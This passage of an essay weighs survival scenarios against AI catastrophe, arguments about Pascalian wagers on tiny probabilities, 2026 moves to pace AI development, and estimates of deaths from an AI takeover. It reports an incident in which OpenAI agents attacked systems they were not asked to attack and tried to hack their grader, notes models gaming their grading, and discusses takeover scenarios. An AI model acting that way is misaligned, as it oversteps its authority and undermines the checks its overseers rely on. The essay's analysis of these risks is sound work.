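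A technical plateau, by contrast, looks less likely in the near term than it did when the paper appeared, though a barrier could still appear later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI.

The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *How humanity could survive the AI crisis*, gives a shorter list: a technical obstacle, alignment that turns out to be easy, or a moratorium. He argues that people who oppose a moratorium are implicitly betting on one of the other two, and should say how confident they are. His challenge is fair, but the list has no clear place for alignment that is hard and gets solved through a great deal of work, which is what many opponents of a moratorium are betting on.

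### From stories to a probability of doom

Cappelen and his co-authors treat the four stories as layers of protection, any one of which is enough. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so

P(doom) = (1 − t) × (1 − c) × (1 − a) × (1 − o)

Here t is the chance of a technical plateau, c the chance of a ban if there is no technical plateau, a the chance of alignment if neither happens, and o the chance that oversight works if everything else has failed. The table covers four of the imagined forecasters. The last two rows, calculated from the same figures, give the share of surviving worlds that a ban and alignment would each account for.

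| | Pessimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 10% | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Cultural plateau | 10% | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Alignment | 10% | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Oversight | 10% | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Doom | 66% | 6% | 22% | 48% |
| Survivors saved by a ban | 26% | 27% | 23% | 55% |
| Survivors saved by alignment | 24% | 13% | 46% | 26% |

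A strong optimist who gave every layer a 90% chance would put the chance of doom at one in ten thousand. (Cappelen and colleagues say this optimist thinks survival is 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does, but that figure is the ratio between their chances of doom. The optimist's chance of survival is only about three times the pessimist's.) They find such optimism unreasonable given the obstacles, and conclude that the risk is at least 5%. Anyone who puts the chance of a plateau at 80% or less must be at least 75% confident in alignment or oversight to put the risk below 5%.

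The four failure chances are multiplied together, so halving any one of them halves the chance of doom. For the cultural plateau fan, cutting the chance that oversight fails from 90% to 45% would do as much good as cutting the chance that a ban fails from 70% to 35%. The last two rows therefore don't show that the alignment fan should work on alignment or the cultural plateau fan on a ban. The better choice depends on which failure chance is easier to cut, and the paper accepts that people also need to know how far they can change each one.

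Work on one layer can also weaken another. In the paper's example, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further development, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the technology and destroys humanity. If, starting from the cultural plateau fan's numbers, better monitoring raises the chance of successful oversight from 10% to 20% but lowers the chance of a ban from 30% to 20%, the probability of doom rises slightly, from 47.9% to 48.6%. A researcher who assumed that humanity would survive through oversight would count only the improvement in oversight.

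### Hoping for accidents

On this account, accidents are one of the more plausible routes to a ban. A serious accident could persuade people that the danger is real and give rival countries an obvious point to agree on. A huge accident would probably lead to a ban but is unlikely to happen, and the small accidents that are likely probably wouldn't be enough. People would also have to see that AI caused the accident and that a minor fix wouldn't have prevented it. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, but cars haven't been banned even though they kill more than a million people a year.

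They recommend what they call accident leveraging, which means preparing to turn an accident into a ban. They also have some reason to prefer holding companies liable after accidents over licensing AI systems in advance, since licensing is more likely to prevent the accidents that could lead to a ban.

Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, replied that this can't be done both effectively and ethically. A regulator who keeps safety rules weak in the hope of an accident uses the victims as a means to protect other people. If regulators don't intend the accident, humanity's survival depends largely on luck, because the accident has to be bad enough to cause a ban but not bad enough to wipe humanity out.

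Her objection is convincing against letting accidents happen, but much weaker against drafting a treaty in advance and proposing it after an accident that people had tried to prevent. The paper is compatible with this view, since it states that its argument doesn't imply that any given accident should be allowed to happen.

Vredenburgh's other criticisms concern the model's basic assumptions. She would count a future as an existential catastrophe if people survived with very little wellbeing, perhaps because AI systems had taken most of the resources. She also draws on Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive risks, such as a nuclear war, and accumulative risks, which resemble a financial crisis. Banks can run down their reserves for years without visible trouble, because a bank that runs short can borrow from another. Then a shock brings the system down. AI could make institutions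 fragile in the same way without becoming extremely powerful, so a technical plateau would not guarantee survival. If worlds with a plateau still carried a 10% risk of this kind, the moderate optimist's chance of doom would rise from about 6% to about 14%.

Accidents are also less useful as warnings of accumulative risk, because little goes visibly wrong before the collapse. Vredenburgh suggests testing how well whole systems would withstand a shock, as central banks have done since the financial crisis.

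She also does not expect careful reflection to lead to caution. Under the precautionary principle, governments should avoid choices that carry a sufficient chance of very serious harm, but they have to decide whether to apply it to each choice separately or to many choices together. If each new AI system adds a 0.2% risk of catastrophe, no single release looks alarming, but a hundred of them carry a combined risk of 18%. Politicians who consider one release at a time may never see a risk high enough for the principle to require them to stop.

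### Surviving without doing especially well

Holden Karnofsky, who has funded and written about AI safety for many years, argued in 2023 that the worlds in which humanity survives might be quite ordinary. He thought humanity had a better than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety hardly grew in size or influence and nobody in it had a surprising insight. He wrote that most successful human efforts look messy from close up, and that flawed measures can still help, just as a bed net with holes still stops some mosquitoes.

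In his account, aligning AI systems of roughly human ability may be easy. Companies have commercial reasons to train their systems accurately, and they could use fairly cheap precautions, such as having some AI systems look for flaws in others or trying to provoke bad behaviour before release. If that worked, safe systems would greatly outnumber dangerous ones. The safe systems could then do alignment research, find security holes, and gather strong enough evidence of danger to persuade governments to set and enforce standards.

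He thought humanity was in the range where extra effort does the most good, well above the flat bottom of the logistic curve. He also suspected that believing that only a miracle could help was convenient for people who wanted to do brilliant research and avoid dull or unpleasant work, such as building a good reputation with regulators.

Some of Karnofsky's assumptions hold less well now. In 2023 the most capable models learned mostly by predicting text, with very little reinforcement learning, in which a system is rewarded for results. Karnofsky found this reassuring because it gave systems few chances to earn rewards through deception. He guessed that the situation would get worse, and it has, because companies now use far more reinforcement learning. In November 2026 Christiano warned that models are learning to game their grading. Amodei's September essay describes an incident in which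 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems they had not been asked to attack and tried to hack the program that graded them. Karnofsky had hoped that cheap precautions would prevent this kind of behaviour.

He was also counting on AI systems to do a lot of safety research. They can now do research, but much of it makes AI more capable, and Amodei fears that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control them. Karnofsky had expected AI to speed up both safety and capabilities research, and thought that safety research might not have to keep up for long if it produced a lasting solution or a clear demonstration of danger.

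Politics, however, has gone better than he assumed. He allowed for almost no growth in the influence of people worried about AI, but by the summer of 2026 some of them were running the leading companies.

### The opening of 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It launched with 1,134 signatures, including those of Amodei and two other Anthropic founders, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories warned that AI companies might be close to automating their own research and that progress could then accelerate beyond human control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" such development. Mowshowitz endorsed the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and stressed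 that it was a request to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one immediately.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped with the wording. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) observed that a cause once led by sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres now had the support of company founders and chief scientists. In early September the New York State Assembly (2026) published an appeal in which the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to agree at once on a framework for pacing.

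Amodei's essay followed about a week later. In a 2024 interview that Cappelen and his co-authors quote, he had said that there was no emergency, only "a line on a graph" that people like him believed in. Now he wanted companies to slow down because of AI's growing role in building AI and the incident with OpenAI's agents. Nobody was hurt, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

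He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He still thought that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He believed that with today's models, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

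Karpf (2026) reported in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Karpf agreed that competition was dangerous but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, and noted that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar and still an adviser, told the companies to slow down themselves if they were worried, and preferred liability for harmful products to a system of government approval (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

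On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed an accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, noted that the accord creates no legally binding rules.

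By the end of November, Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators, and the White House had taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) then outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit the speed at which AI builds better AI. One limit would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. It would take four to twelve such waits to gain the year or two Amodei had hoped for. He also disclosed a training delay at Anthropic (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the industry's leaders would write rules to suit themselves. He had made a similar complaint in October about a bill written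 by Anthropic, saying the bill would eventually burden much smaller companies.

So an opening appeared that the gloomiest forecasters had discounted. Yudkowsky had expected nobody to listen, and had named Facebook's laboratory as the one that would carry on if others held back. Employees of Meta, Facebook's parent company, signed the letter, and Meta itself signed the accord. The people best placed to use the opening were company insiders, independent evaluators, and lawmakers who had already passed AI laws. They had built the kind of access and reputation that Karnofsky recommended. MIRI had a draft agreement ready but wanted a halt, which Amodei still calls infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

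The results so far are modest. The companies have made promises, one of them has given evaluators access, and Congress has bills to consider, but no federal law limits the pace of development. This fits what Cappelen and his co-authors expected of small accidents. The incident with OpenAI's agents was alarming enough to change some minds, but it hurt nobody, and Amodei himself warned that people could easily dismiss it as one company's failure.

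How much a pessimist should update depends on how likely these events would have been in a world where the race can't be stopped. Suppose someone had thought there was a 4% chance that the major companies and governments would cooperate to slow AI. If the events of 2026 were ten times as likely in a world where such cooperation is possible, that chance should rise to 29%. If they were only twice as likely, it should rise to about 8%. Letters and voluntary accords require little sacrifice, and companies might well sign them while racing as hard as ever, so the lower figure seems more accurate for those. A company that delays its own training gives its rivals an advantage, so a delay is better evidence, and a binding limit that the companies obeyed would be better still.

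Haggstrom strongly objects to people calling a moratorium impossible, because their fatalism helps make it impossible. The events of 2026 give his view some support. If everyone who thought a slowdown was hopeless in 2022 had stopped preparing for one, there would have been fewer laws, evaluators and draft agreements to use four years later.

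## Whether the argument depends on tiny probabilities

Someone who thinks the events of 2026 doubled the chance of a cooperative slowdown, from 4% to 8%, is still betting on something unlikely. Critics call such bets Pascalian, meaning that they rely on high stakes to make up for a very low probability of success. This charge is hard to judge until the critic says which probability is too low, because people use "our chances" for at least three different ones.

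### Three probabilities

The argument involves three different probabilities. The first is the probability of the winnable case, in which people can still prevent catastrophe. The second is the chance that everyone's combined work would succeed in that case. The third, which is much smaller, is the chance that one particular person's work would turn failure into success.

Suppose the winnable case has a probability of 5%, and the collective effort would succeed in it 10% of the time. Suppose also that 100,000 people share the work equally, so that each adds one in a million to the chance of success. These numbers are invented. The effort as a whole then has a 0.5% chance, or one in 200, of saving humanity. Each person's chance of making the difference is 5% of one in a million, or one in 20 million. (The 10% is already in that figure, because dividing it among 100,000 people is what gives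 one in a million.)

A one in 20 million chance of preventing a catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people now alive is worth 400 lives in expectation. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) cites a 2019 estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that the Against Malaria Foundation prevents one young child's death for every $3,710 it receives. At that rate, saving 400 lives would cost about $1.5 million. A career in AI safety with this chance of success would therefore do better than funding bed nets only if it cost less than that in salary and forgone donations. On these numbers, which count only people alive today, the work is a reasonable choice but not an overwhelming one.

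The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *Pascal's mugging* compares work on existential risk to voting. Suppose a voter has a one in 20 million chance of deciding an election in a country of 60 million people, and the better government would be worth $500 to each person. The vote's expected value to the country is then $1,500, and few people would say the voter had fallen for a trick.

The comparison with voting is limited because a career takes decades rather than an hour, and because work on AI can make catastrophe more likely, while a vote can't help the other side. If a person in the example had a 60% chance of lowering the risk by one in a million and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected gain would fall from 400 lives to 80.

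### Estimating one person's effect

Someone deciding whether to enter the field posted a table on the Effective Altruism Forum that estimates the value of a career in AI safety under a range of opinions. The author gave human-level AI a 20% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 50% chance within 50, which looks very slow by late-2026 standards. In worlds where AI would be misaligned by default and safety work could plausibly matter, the author gave the research community a 10% chance of averting disaster. The author then divided that chance by the expected number of researchers to get each person's share.

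With 1,000 researchers, the share is one in 10,000, a hundred times the figure in the example above. If those worlds had a 5% probability, one career would save an expected 40,000 people alive today. Most of the hundredfold difference between the two estimates comes from different guesses about how many people will do the work.

A commenter objected that the share is an average, and that an extra researcher usually adds less than that. A field of 500 people probably has much more than half the chance of success of a field of 1,000. The commenter suggested assuming instead that each doubling of total effort removes a fixed part of the risk, perhaps 5–10%. Adding one person to 1,000 is about 0.0014 of a doubling, so it would remove between 1/14,000 and 1/7,000 of the risk. That is close to the original estimate of 1/10,000, as the commenter had expected.

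Another reader thought a few exceptional people would do most of the good. The author replied that newcomers don't know where they will rank, so they should expect to make an average contribution until they learn more. This is fair for a first decision, but someone who has worked in the field for five years has considerable evidence about their own ability and should use it.

The author concluded that someone would need a rather specific set of confident beliefs to think the work unimportant. A third reader pointed out that some of the largest numbers came from the enormous value of the far future. The author maintained that, even without counting future people, the work was worthwhile under all but the two most sceptical sets of opinions. Those two sets include near-certainty that humanity will soon go extinct anyway, which is the view of the people who most need the wager.

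### Pascal's mugging

*Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky 2007) imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill an enormous number of people. The number is far too big to write out, but a few symbols can express it. One step of the notation turns two threes into 7,625,597,484,987. The next gives a tower of that many threes, each the exponent of the one below, and the stranger's number is one step beyond that.

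Nobody believes the stranger, but it is hard to justify a probability small enough for an expected-value calculation to favor refusing. Formal versions of Occam's razor assign lower probabilities to hypotheses that need longer computer programs to describe them. A very short program can describe a gigantic number, so the stranger can increase the threat much faster than its probability falls. Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than pay, but he could not say exactly what was wrong with the reasoning. He worried that an AI built to follow it would act on such threats and neglect everything else.

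Nick Bostrom retold the story in the journal *Analysis* in 2009, with Pascal as the victim. The mugger has forgotten his weapon, so instead of threatening Pascal, he offers him a thousand quadrillion happy days in return for his wallet. A one in ten quadrillion chance that the mugger keeps his word would have an expected value of a hundred happy days, which is worth more than the contents of most wallets.

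In Pascal's mugging, the mugger picks the size of the prize after hearing the victim's doubts and gives no evidence except his own claim. In the worked example above, the prize is fixed at the eight billion people who exist. Lowering the chance of the winnable case from 5% to 0.05% therefore cuts the expected number of lives saved from 400 to 4. Someone who responds to the lower chance by adding ever larger future populations to the prize is behaving like the mugger.

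Yudkowsky has told people who work on existential risk not to argue from tiny probabilities. His first reason is that if something has only a minute chance of affecting humanity's fate, something else probably has a much better chance and should get the money. This depends on better options existing, and the bleak forecast in his 2022 essay makes it hard to see what they would be. His second reason is that someone who says the probability doesn't matter, however small, no longer has to answer objections or provide evidence. This applies to anyone who uses the wager to end an argument.

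### The devil's tickets

Refusing to pay the mugger is much easier than finding a general rule that justifies the refusal. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) illustrates the difficulty with a story. God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth 10 years that works with a probability of 99.9%. That seems an excellent trade, and so does each later one, which again multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the ticket promises 10^50,000 years but has less than a one in 10^21 chance of working, and the person dies that night.

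A series of trades can be disastrous even if each trade looks good. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory for ranking uncertain prospects has one of three unattractive implications.

| Type of theory | What it accepts |
|---|---|
| Reckless | For any sure gain and any chance, however tiny, some finite prize is large enough to make the gamble better |
| Timid | Sometimes no increase in a prize, however large, makes up for a tiny fall in its probability |
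| Non-transitive | A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C |

Many philosophers call the reckless view fanaticism. Maximizing expected value leads to it whenever there is no limit to how valuable an outcome can be. If infinite prizes are possible, recklessness has the unpleasant consequence that a person must prefer any chance of eternal happiness, however remote, to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas also use recklessness to construct a gamble that is better than every one of its possible prizes.

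Timid theories have consequences that are nearly as hard to accept. Suppose a raffle offers a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. It is then changed so that a winning ticket has a 99% chance of saving 10,000 lives and a 1% chance of saving 999. This is surely better. After a thousand such changes, each multiplying the larger prize by ten and reducing the smaller one by one life, a winning ticket has a 99% chance of saving a vast number of people and a 1% chance of saving nobody. The overall chance of saving anyone has dropped only from 10% to 9.9%, but a timid theory can imply that the final raffle is no better than the original. Timid theories can also make the value of helping people here depend on how well life went in distant galaxies long ago. If value has an upper limit and the universe is already close to it, ending extreme poverty would add almost no value.

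Wilkinson thinks these problems are serious enough to make fanaticism the better choice. In his main example, a donor can spend $2,000 on bed nets, which would certainly save one life, or on research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a minute chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible. Wilkinson admits his own intuition favours the bed nets. But he argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism in general must let their choices depend on events they can't affect, such as how people fared in ancient Egypt. They may also have to refuse a gamble even though they know they would accept it if they learned more, whatever they learned.

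He also gives reasons to distrust the intuition. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in 1,000,000. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These errors show that intuitions about small chances are unreliable, though they don't show that fanaticism is true. They may matter more to the wager than to the positronium research, because a supporter of the wager might give the winnable case a chance of around 1%. Someone who feels that such a chance is "basically zero" may be making the same mistake as the people who refused insurance.

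### Ignoring very small chances

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed treating very small probabilities as zero. Some philosophers still defend versions of this rule, which would let them refuse the mugger and fund the bed nets.

The main difficulty with a rule that ignores tiny probabilities is deciding what counts as one outcome. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a 50% chance of ten happy years. Those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a minute probability. If the rule were applied to each of these separately, it would exclude them all, and a very good offer would count as worthless.

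They repair the rule by applying it only to the extremes. They rank the possible outcomes from worst to best and let those at either end, where the combined probability is below some threshold, only break ties. The ten happy years then count in full. But the threshold still produces strange results. A chance just below it of creating 10^80 good lives is no better than a chance just above it of creating one.

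Whether such a rule would dismiss AI safety work depends on whether people apply it to one person's chance of making the difference or to the whole group's chance. Beckstead and Thomas use a threshold of 1 in 100,000 as an illustration. In the worked example, one person's chance of making the difference is 200 times smaller than that, so someone who applied the rule to their own chance would not do the work. If all 100,000 people did the same, they would together give up a 1 in 200 chance of saving humanity, which is 500 times larger than the threshold. For the same reason, people who applied the rule to their own chance of deciding an election would not vote.

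The repaired rule avoids this because it applies to the probability of an outcome, not to how much one person changes that probability. If the safe case has a probability of 15%, humanity's overall chance of survival is 15.5%. That is far above the threshold, so even a one in 20 million improvement in it counts under the rule. A person can therefore ignore very small probabilities and still accept the wager at 5%.

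A rule of ignoring tiny probabilities can exclude some of the more extravagant claims about the far future. But Kosonen argues in *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* that people who follow such a rule should still give priority to the long-term future, so it may exclude fewer of these claims than its supporters hope.

### When the chance is 5%, and when it is minute

None of these puzzles gives a good reason to reject the wager at 5%. Timid and reckless theories differ on chances that can be arbitrarily small, and a person can refuse the devil's last ticket while accepting a 5% chance of something very valuable. The ticket still has about a 5% chance of working after 3,000 of the 50,000 trades.

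Suppose instead that the chance of the winnable case is one in a billion. Working on prevention is still better than doing nothing if it requires no sacrifice. But the combined careers of 100,000 people would save only 0.8 of a present life in expectation, and a single $3,710 donation to the malaria charity would do more. To justify the careers, someone would have to count future people. With a septillion (10^24) of them, each career would save a billion lives in expectation, but the argument would depend on the kind of reasoning that the mugging and the devil's tickets put in doubt.

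The argument can depend on tiny probabilities even when estimates of the danger are high. Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, defends the argument that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk. He concludes only that the risk is above zero, but adds that he doesn't mean "very small" and isn't making an argument like Pascal's wager. He puts the risk over the next hundred years at around 10%. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, a post on the blog Thing of Things, observes that people in AI safety give figures such as 10%, 20% or 50% for extinction within a decade. Its author's own guess is about 1%, roughly the share of people with red hair, which people have no trouble thinking about.

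Both are right that a 10% risk of catastrophe is an ordinary probability and a good reason for precautions. But the wager depends on the chance of preventing the catastrophe, which can be minute even when the catastrophe is nearly certain. Someone who is 99.9999999% sure that catastrophe can no longer be prevented thinks the danger is extremely high, but their reason to work on it is thoroughly Pascalian because it rests on a one-in-a-billion chance that prevention is still possible.

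A commenter on the post raised a different problem. People who compare AI safety to Pascal's wager are often thinking of the claim that the future could contain septillions of people, so even the slightest reduction in risk matters more than anything else. The argument can depend on tiny probabilities in this way even if the chance of the winnable case is 5%. If a septillion lives are at stake, cutting the risk by one part in 10^20 saves 10,000 lives in expectation, and almost any scheme can claim a reduction that small. The commenter added that a high risk of extinction soon makes such a vast future less likely. That lowers the value of surviving the near-term risk only if the danger continues afterwards. If every later century also carried a 50% risk, humanity would have less than a 0.1% chance of lasting another thousand years.

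Tarsney (2023) compared work aimed at the far future with work aimed at the near future, using models in which lasting effects are harder to predict the further ahead they lie. His results were mixed overall, but the case for the far future looked robust if people were willing to act on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs. Supporters of the wager can avoid this dispute by first counting only the benefits to people alive today. If the work is worthwhile on that basis, including the far future can only strengthen the case. Otherwise, they should acknowledge that their case depends on the far future.

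Some people accept the comparison with Pascal. Philosophy Now's *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* discusses the view that AI is too dangerous to create because any probability of an infinite loss outweighs every finite gain. It suggests ignoring risks below some threshold of plausibility, to exclude far-fetched dangers such as a particle collider producing a black hole that swallows the Earth. But the argument treats a 1% risk and a 60% risk alike if both are above the threshold, so it doesn't help a government decide how much to give up for safety.

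### Many gods and rival plans

An old objection to Pascal applies to the AI wager at any probability. *Where Does Pascal's Wager Fail?* describes it as the many gods argument. God might punish everyone who isn't a Christian, but a different god might punish everyone who is, so the possibilities are supposed to cancel out and leave no reason to choose any religion. Yudkowsky's version includes a "Professor God" who admits only atheists to heaven.

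The AI wager has the same trouble with rival plans, because identical reasoning can support plans that conflict. One person thinks humanity's only hope is to cooperate with the AI companies by doing safety research inside them, placing evaluators there and helping them agree on standards. Another thinks the only hope is to halt the companies by treaty. Each can argue that if their plan can't work, we are lost anyway, so they should act as if it can.

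Cooperation can make a halt harder to achieve. Safety researchers, who have a motive to speak well of their employers, may reassure politicians that the companies have the problem under control. The physicist Michael Nielsen has suggested that one of the biggest effects of concern about AI risk was to help create OpenAI and DeepMind, which sped up AI development. Campaigning for a halt can also damage cooperation. Companies may shut out researchers they regard as enemies, and politicians who dislike the idea of a halt may reject modest rules too.

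Suppose the 5% chance that the situation is winnable splits into a 3% chance that cooperation is the better route and a 2% chance that a halt is. The table gives invented effects on the chance of survival, in percentage points. Suppose also that these effects add up if people pursue both plans.

| | Cooperation worlds (3%) | Halt worlds (2%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation plan | +10 | −6 | +0.18 |
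| Halt plan | −8 | +15 | +0.06 |
| Both plans | +2 | +9 | +0.24 |

If we assume that cooperation can work, it gains 10 points, and if we assume that a halt can work, it gains 15, but neither figure includes the harm. Overall, cooperation is three times as good as a halt. But if one percentage point of probability moves from the cooperation worlds to the halt worlds, cooperation is worth 0.02 points and a halt is worth 0.29. The total chance of the winnable case is still 5%, so the wager is exactly as strong as before, even though the ranking has reversed.

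The plans would cancel out completely only if their benefits and harms happened to balance. In a discussion titled *Pascal's mugging and abandoning credences*, one participant suspected that all work for the long-term future was uncertain enough to cancel out. Another replied that many claims are more plausible than their opposites, such as the claim that some pandemic preparations are more likely to reduce the risk of extinction than to increase it. That reply is convincing for pandemic preparations but weaker for AI, where informed people disagree about whether a given plan helps or harms.

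Wager arguments about AI also share a perverse feature of Pascal's wager. If a tolerant god forgives unbelievers and a strict god doesn't, a gambler should lean towards the strict one, because being wrong about the tolerant god does no harm. Campaigners can likewise make their own plan look better by exaggerating the harm a rival plan would do. If supporters of a halt convinced people that cooperation would lose 15 points in the halt worlds instead of 6, the cooperation plan's overall value would fall from 0.18 points to zero, even if nobody had learned anything about whether a halt was possible.

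People can collect evidence about companies and governments, whereas Pascal thought reason couldn't settle the question of God. If cooperation can work, companies should sometimes accept limits that put them at a disadvantage. Anthropic's training delay is a small sign of that. If a halt can work, governments should be willing to pay for inspections and let rivals inspect them. Supporters of each plan could say in advance which events would make them switch to the other.

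People could also look for work that helps whichever plan is right. For example, methods for checking how much computing power a company is using would help enforce either a shared speed limit or a ban. If such work added 5 points in both kinds of world, it would add 0.25 points overall, slightly more than pursuing both plans at once. The 0.25 would stay the same however people divided the 5% between cooperation and a halt.

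The choice between the plans can also depend on personal circumstances. A security engineer whom the companies trust may have a lot of influence inside one but very little over a treaty, and the reverse is probably true of a former arms-control negotiator. In the table, pursuing both plans is better than pursuing either alone, so the engineer and the negotiator could both be right to follow their own. They would still need to talk to limit the damage they do to each other's efforts, and they are less likely to talk if each believes it is already too late for the other's plan to work.

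## What can still be gained if catastrophe can no longer be prevented

Two people who disagree about how to prevent catastrophe can usually ignore the cases where it can no longer be prevented, because neither plan would change the outcome there. But those cases matter if one of the options is mitigation, which means reducing the harm, helping people recover, or securing a less bad outcome after prevention has wholly or partly failed. Much of the value of mitigation lies in those cases, so anyone who ignores them will undervalue it.

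The wager's premise can mean that work on prevention changes nothing if catastrophe can no longer be prevented, which is roughly true by definition, or that nothing anyone does in that case matters. Someone who uses the wager to justify spending the whole budget on prevention needs the second claim, which is much harder to defend.

### The same step in ethics

Philosophers have debated a similar premise in a wager about whether anything matters. Moral nihilism is the view that nothing is good, bad, right or wrong. Ross (2006), in *Rejecting ethical deflationism*, argued that people should set such views aside when deciding what to do, however probable they are. Suppose someone has to send a runaway trolley left or right, and gives a probability of 1% to a moral theory that favours left and 99% to nihilism. Only the moral theory provides a reason to choose one direction over the other, so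 they should go left even though they think the theory is probably false.

Tomasik, in *Why the Modesty Argument for Moral Realism Fails*, writes out a closely related wager as a sum. It concerns moral realism, the view that there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks. If P is the probability of moral realism, an action's expected value is

P × (its value if moral realism is true) + (1 − P) × 0

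Tomasik rejects the zero, because most people who don't believe in moral truths still care what happens to themselves and others.

William MacAskill raised a different objection to Ross's argument, which Tarsney (2018) explains in *Rejecting Supererogationism*. Nihilism implies that left and right can't be compared, not that they are equally good, and treating "can't be compared" as "no reason either way" can make a person's preferences circular. Suppose one theory ranks A above B, a second ranks B above C, and a third ranks C above A. Under each theory, the remaining option can't be compared with the other two. Someone who gives some credence to all three, and ignores whichever theories can't compare a given pair, will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

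Tarsney repairs Ross's argument with a weaker definition of equality, in which two options count as equal if neither is better than the other and they compare in the same way with everything else. Under nihilism nothing is better than anything else, so all options count as equal. But Tarsney finds another problem more worrying. A person who thinks nihilism is 99% likely must also think that any rule about what people should do is at least 99% likely to be false, including the rule that they should ignore nihilism. Ross's argument may survive only if some rules of rationality apply to people who don't believe them.

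An objection like MacAskill's applies to the AI wager. People may be unable to say whether quick extinction is better or worse than centuries of life under an AI's control. That doesn't make the two equal, so it doesn't justify treating the difference in their value as zero.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses a thought experiment to test whether a scenario can be given zero value. An angel named Martha knows whether there are moral facts beyond the facts of the natural world. She offers to give you $100 if there are, and to burn you, your family and a hundred innocent children alive if there aren't. Someone who gives such moral facts a probability of 1%, and thinks nothing matters without them, should accept, because the deal is worth $1 in expectation and the burning counts for nothing. Carlsmith considers this a terrible deal. Things might matter even if the natural world is all there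 is, and most people would object to being burned alive even if nihilism were true.

In a milder case with the same lesson, suppose you give 10% probability to non-natural moral facts, 1% to things mattering without them, and 89% to nihilism. A red button saves one life if there are non-natural moral facts, and a blue button saves ten if there aren't. The buttons are equally good by the wager's arithmetic, although the blue one has a 90% chance of saving ten people and the red one a 10% chance of saving one. Carlsmith also warns against going further and conditioning on the favoured view, because a person who did that would expect to win the $100 even after watching a friend take the deal and burn.

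Now suppose Martha makes an AI researcher a similar offer. If catastrophe can still be prevented, she will give $100 to safety research. If it can't, everyone alive will die ten years sooner. A researcher who valued lost cases, where catastrophe can't be prevented, at zero would accept. Anyone who refuses thinks that something is at stake in those cases, though how much is still an open question. Valuing them at zero is also harder to defend here than in ethics, because suffering isn't bad if nihilism is true, but everyone agrees that the suffering of people in a lost case is bad.

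### How many people die, and how soon

Catastrophe includes a permanent loss of control that most people survive, so the death toll can vary enormously even when catastrophe can no longer be prevented. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AI takes over, the expected death toll is about half of the people then alive, and the chance of human extinction is 25%. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

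People might die because killing them makes the takeover easier, because the AI's industry boils the oceans or consumes the biosphere, or because the AI wants them dead. Greenblatt thinks the third is unlikely. He expects keeping people alive would delay industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach, so even a very slight motive to spare them might be enough. He puts the chance of such a motive at about 85% and the chance that it would be too weak at about 20%, so the chance that it exists and is strong enough is roughly 70%. Such a motive would do much less to protect people during the takeover itself.

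Others are more pessimistic. One commenter gave at most a 10–15% chance that the AI would care even a little. John Clark Levin thinks industry is unlikely to kill humans gradually and incidentally, because he expects them to fight back. He expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, and his estimates imply that about 89% of people would die. If he is right, mitigation could achieve less, because few scenarios would have a large death toll that someone could have reduced.

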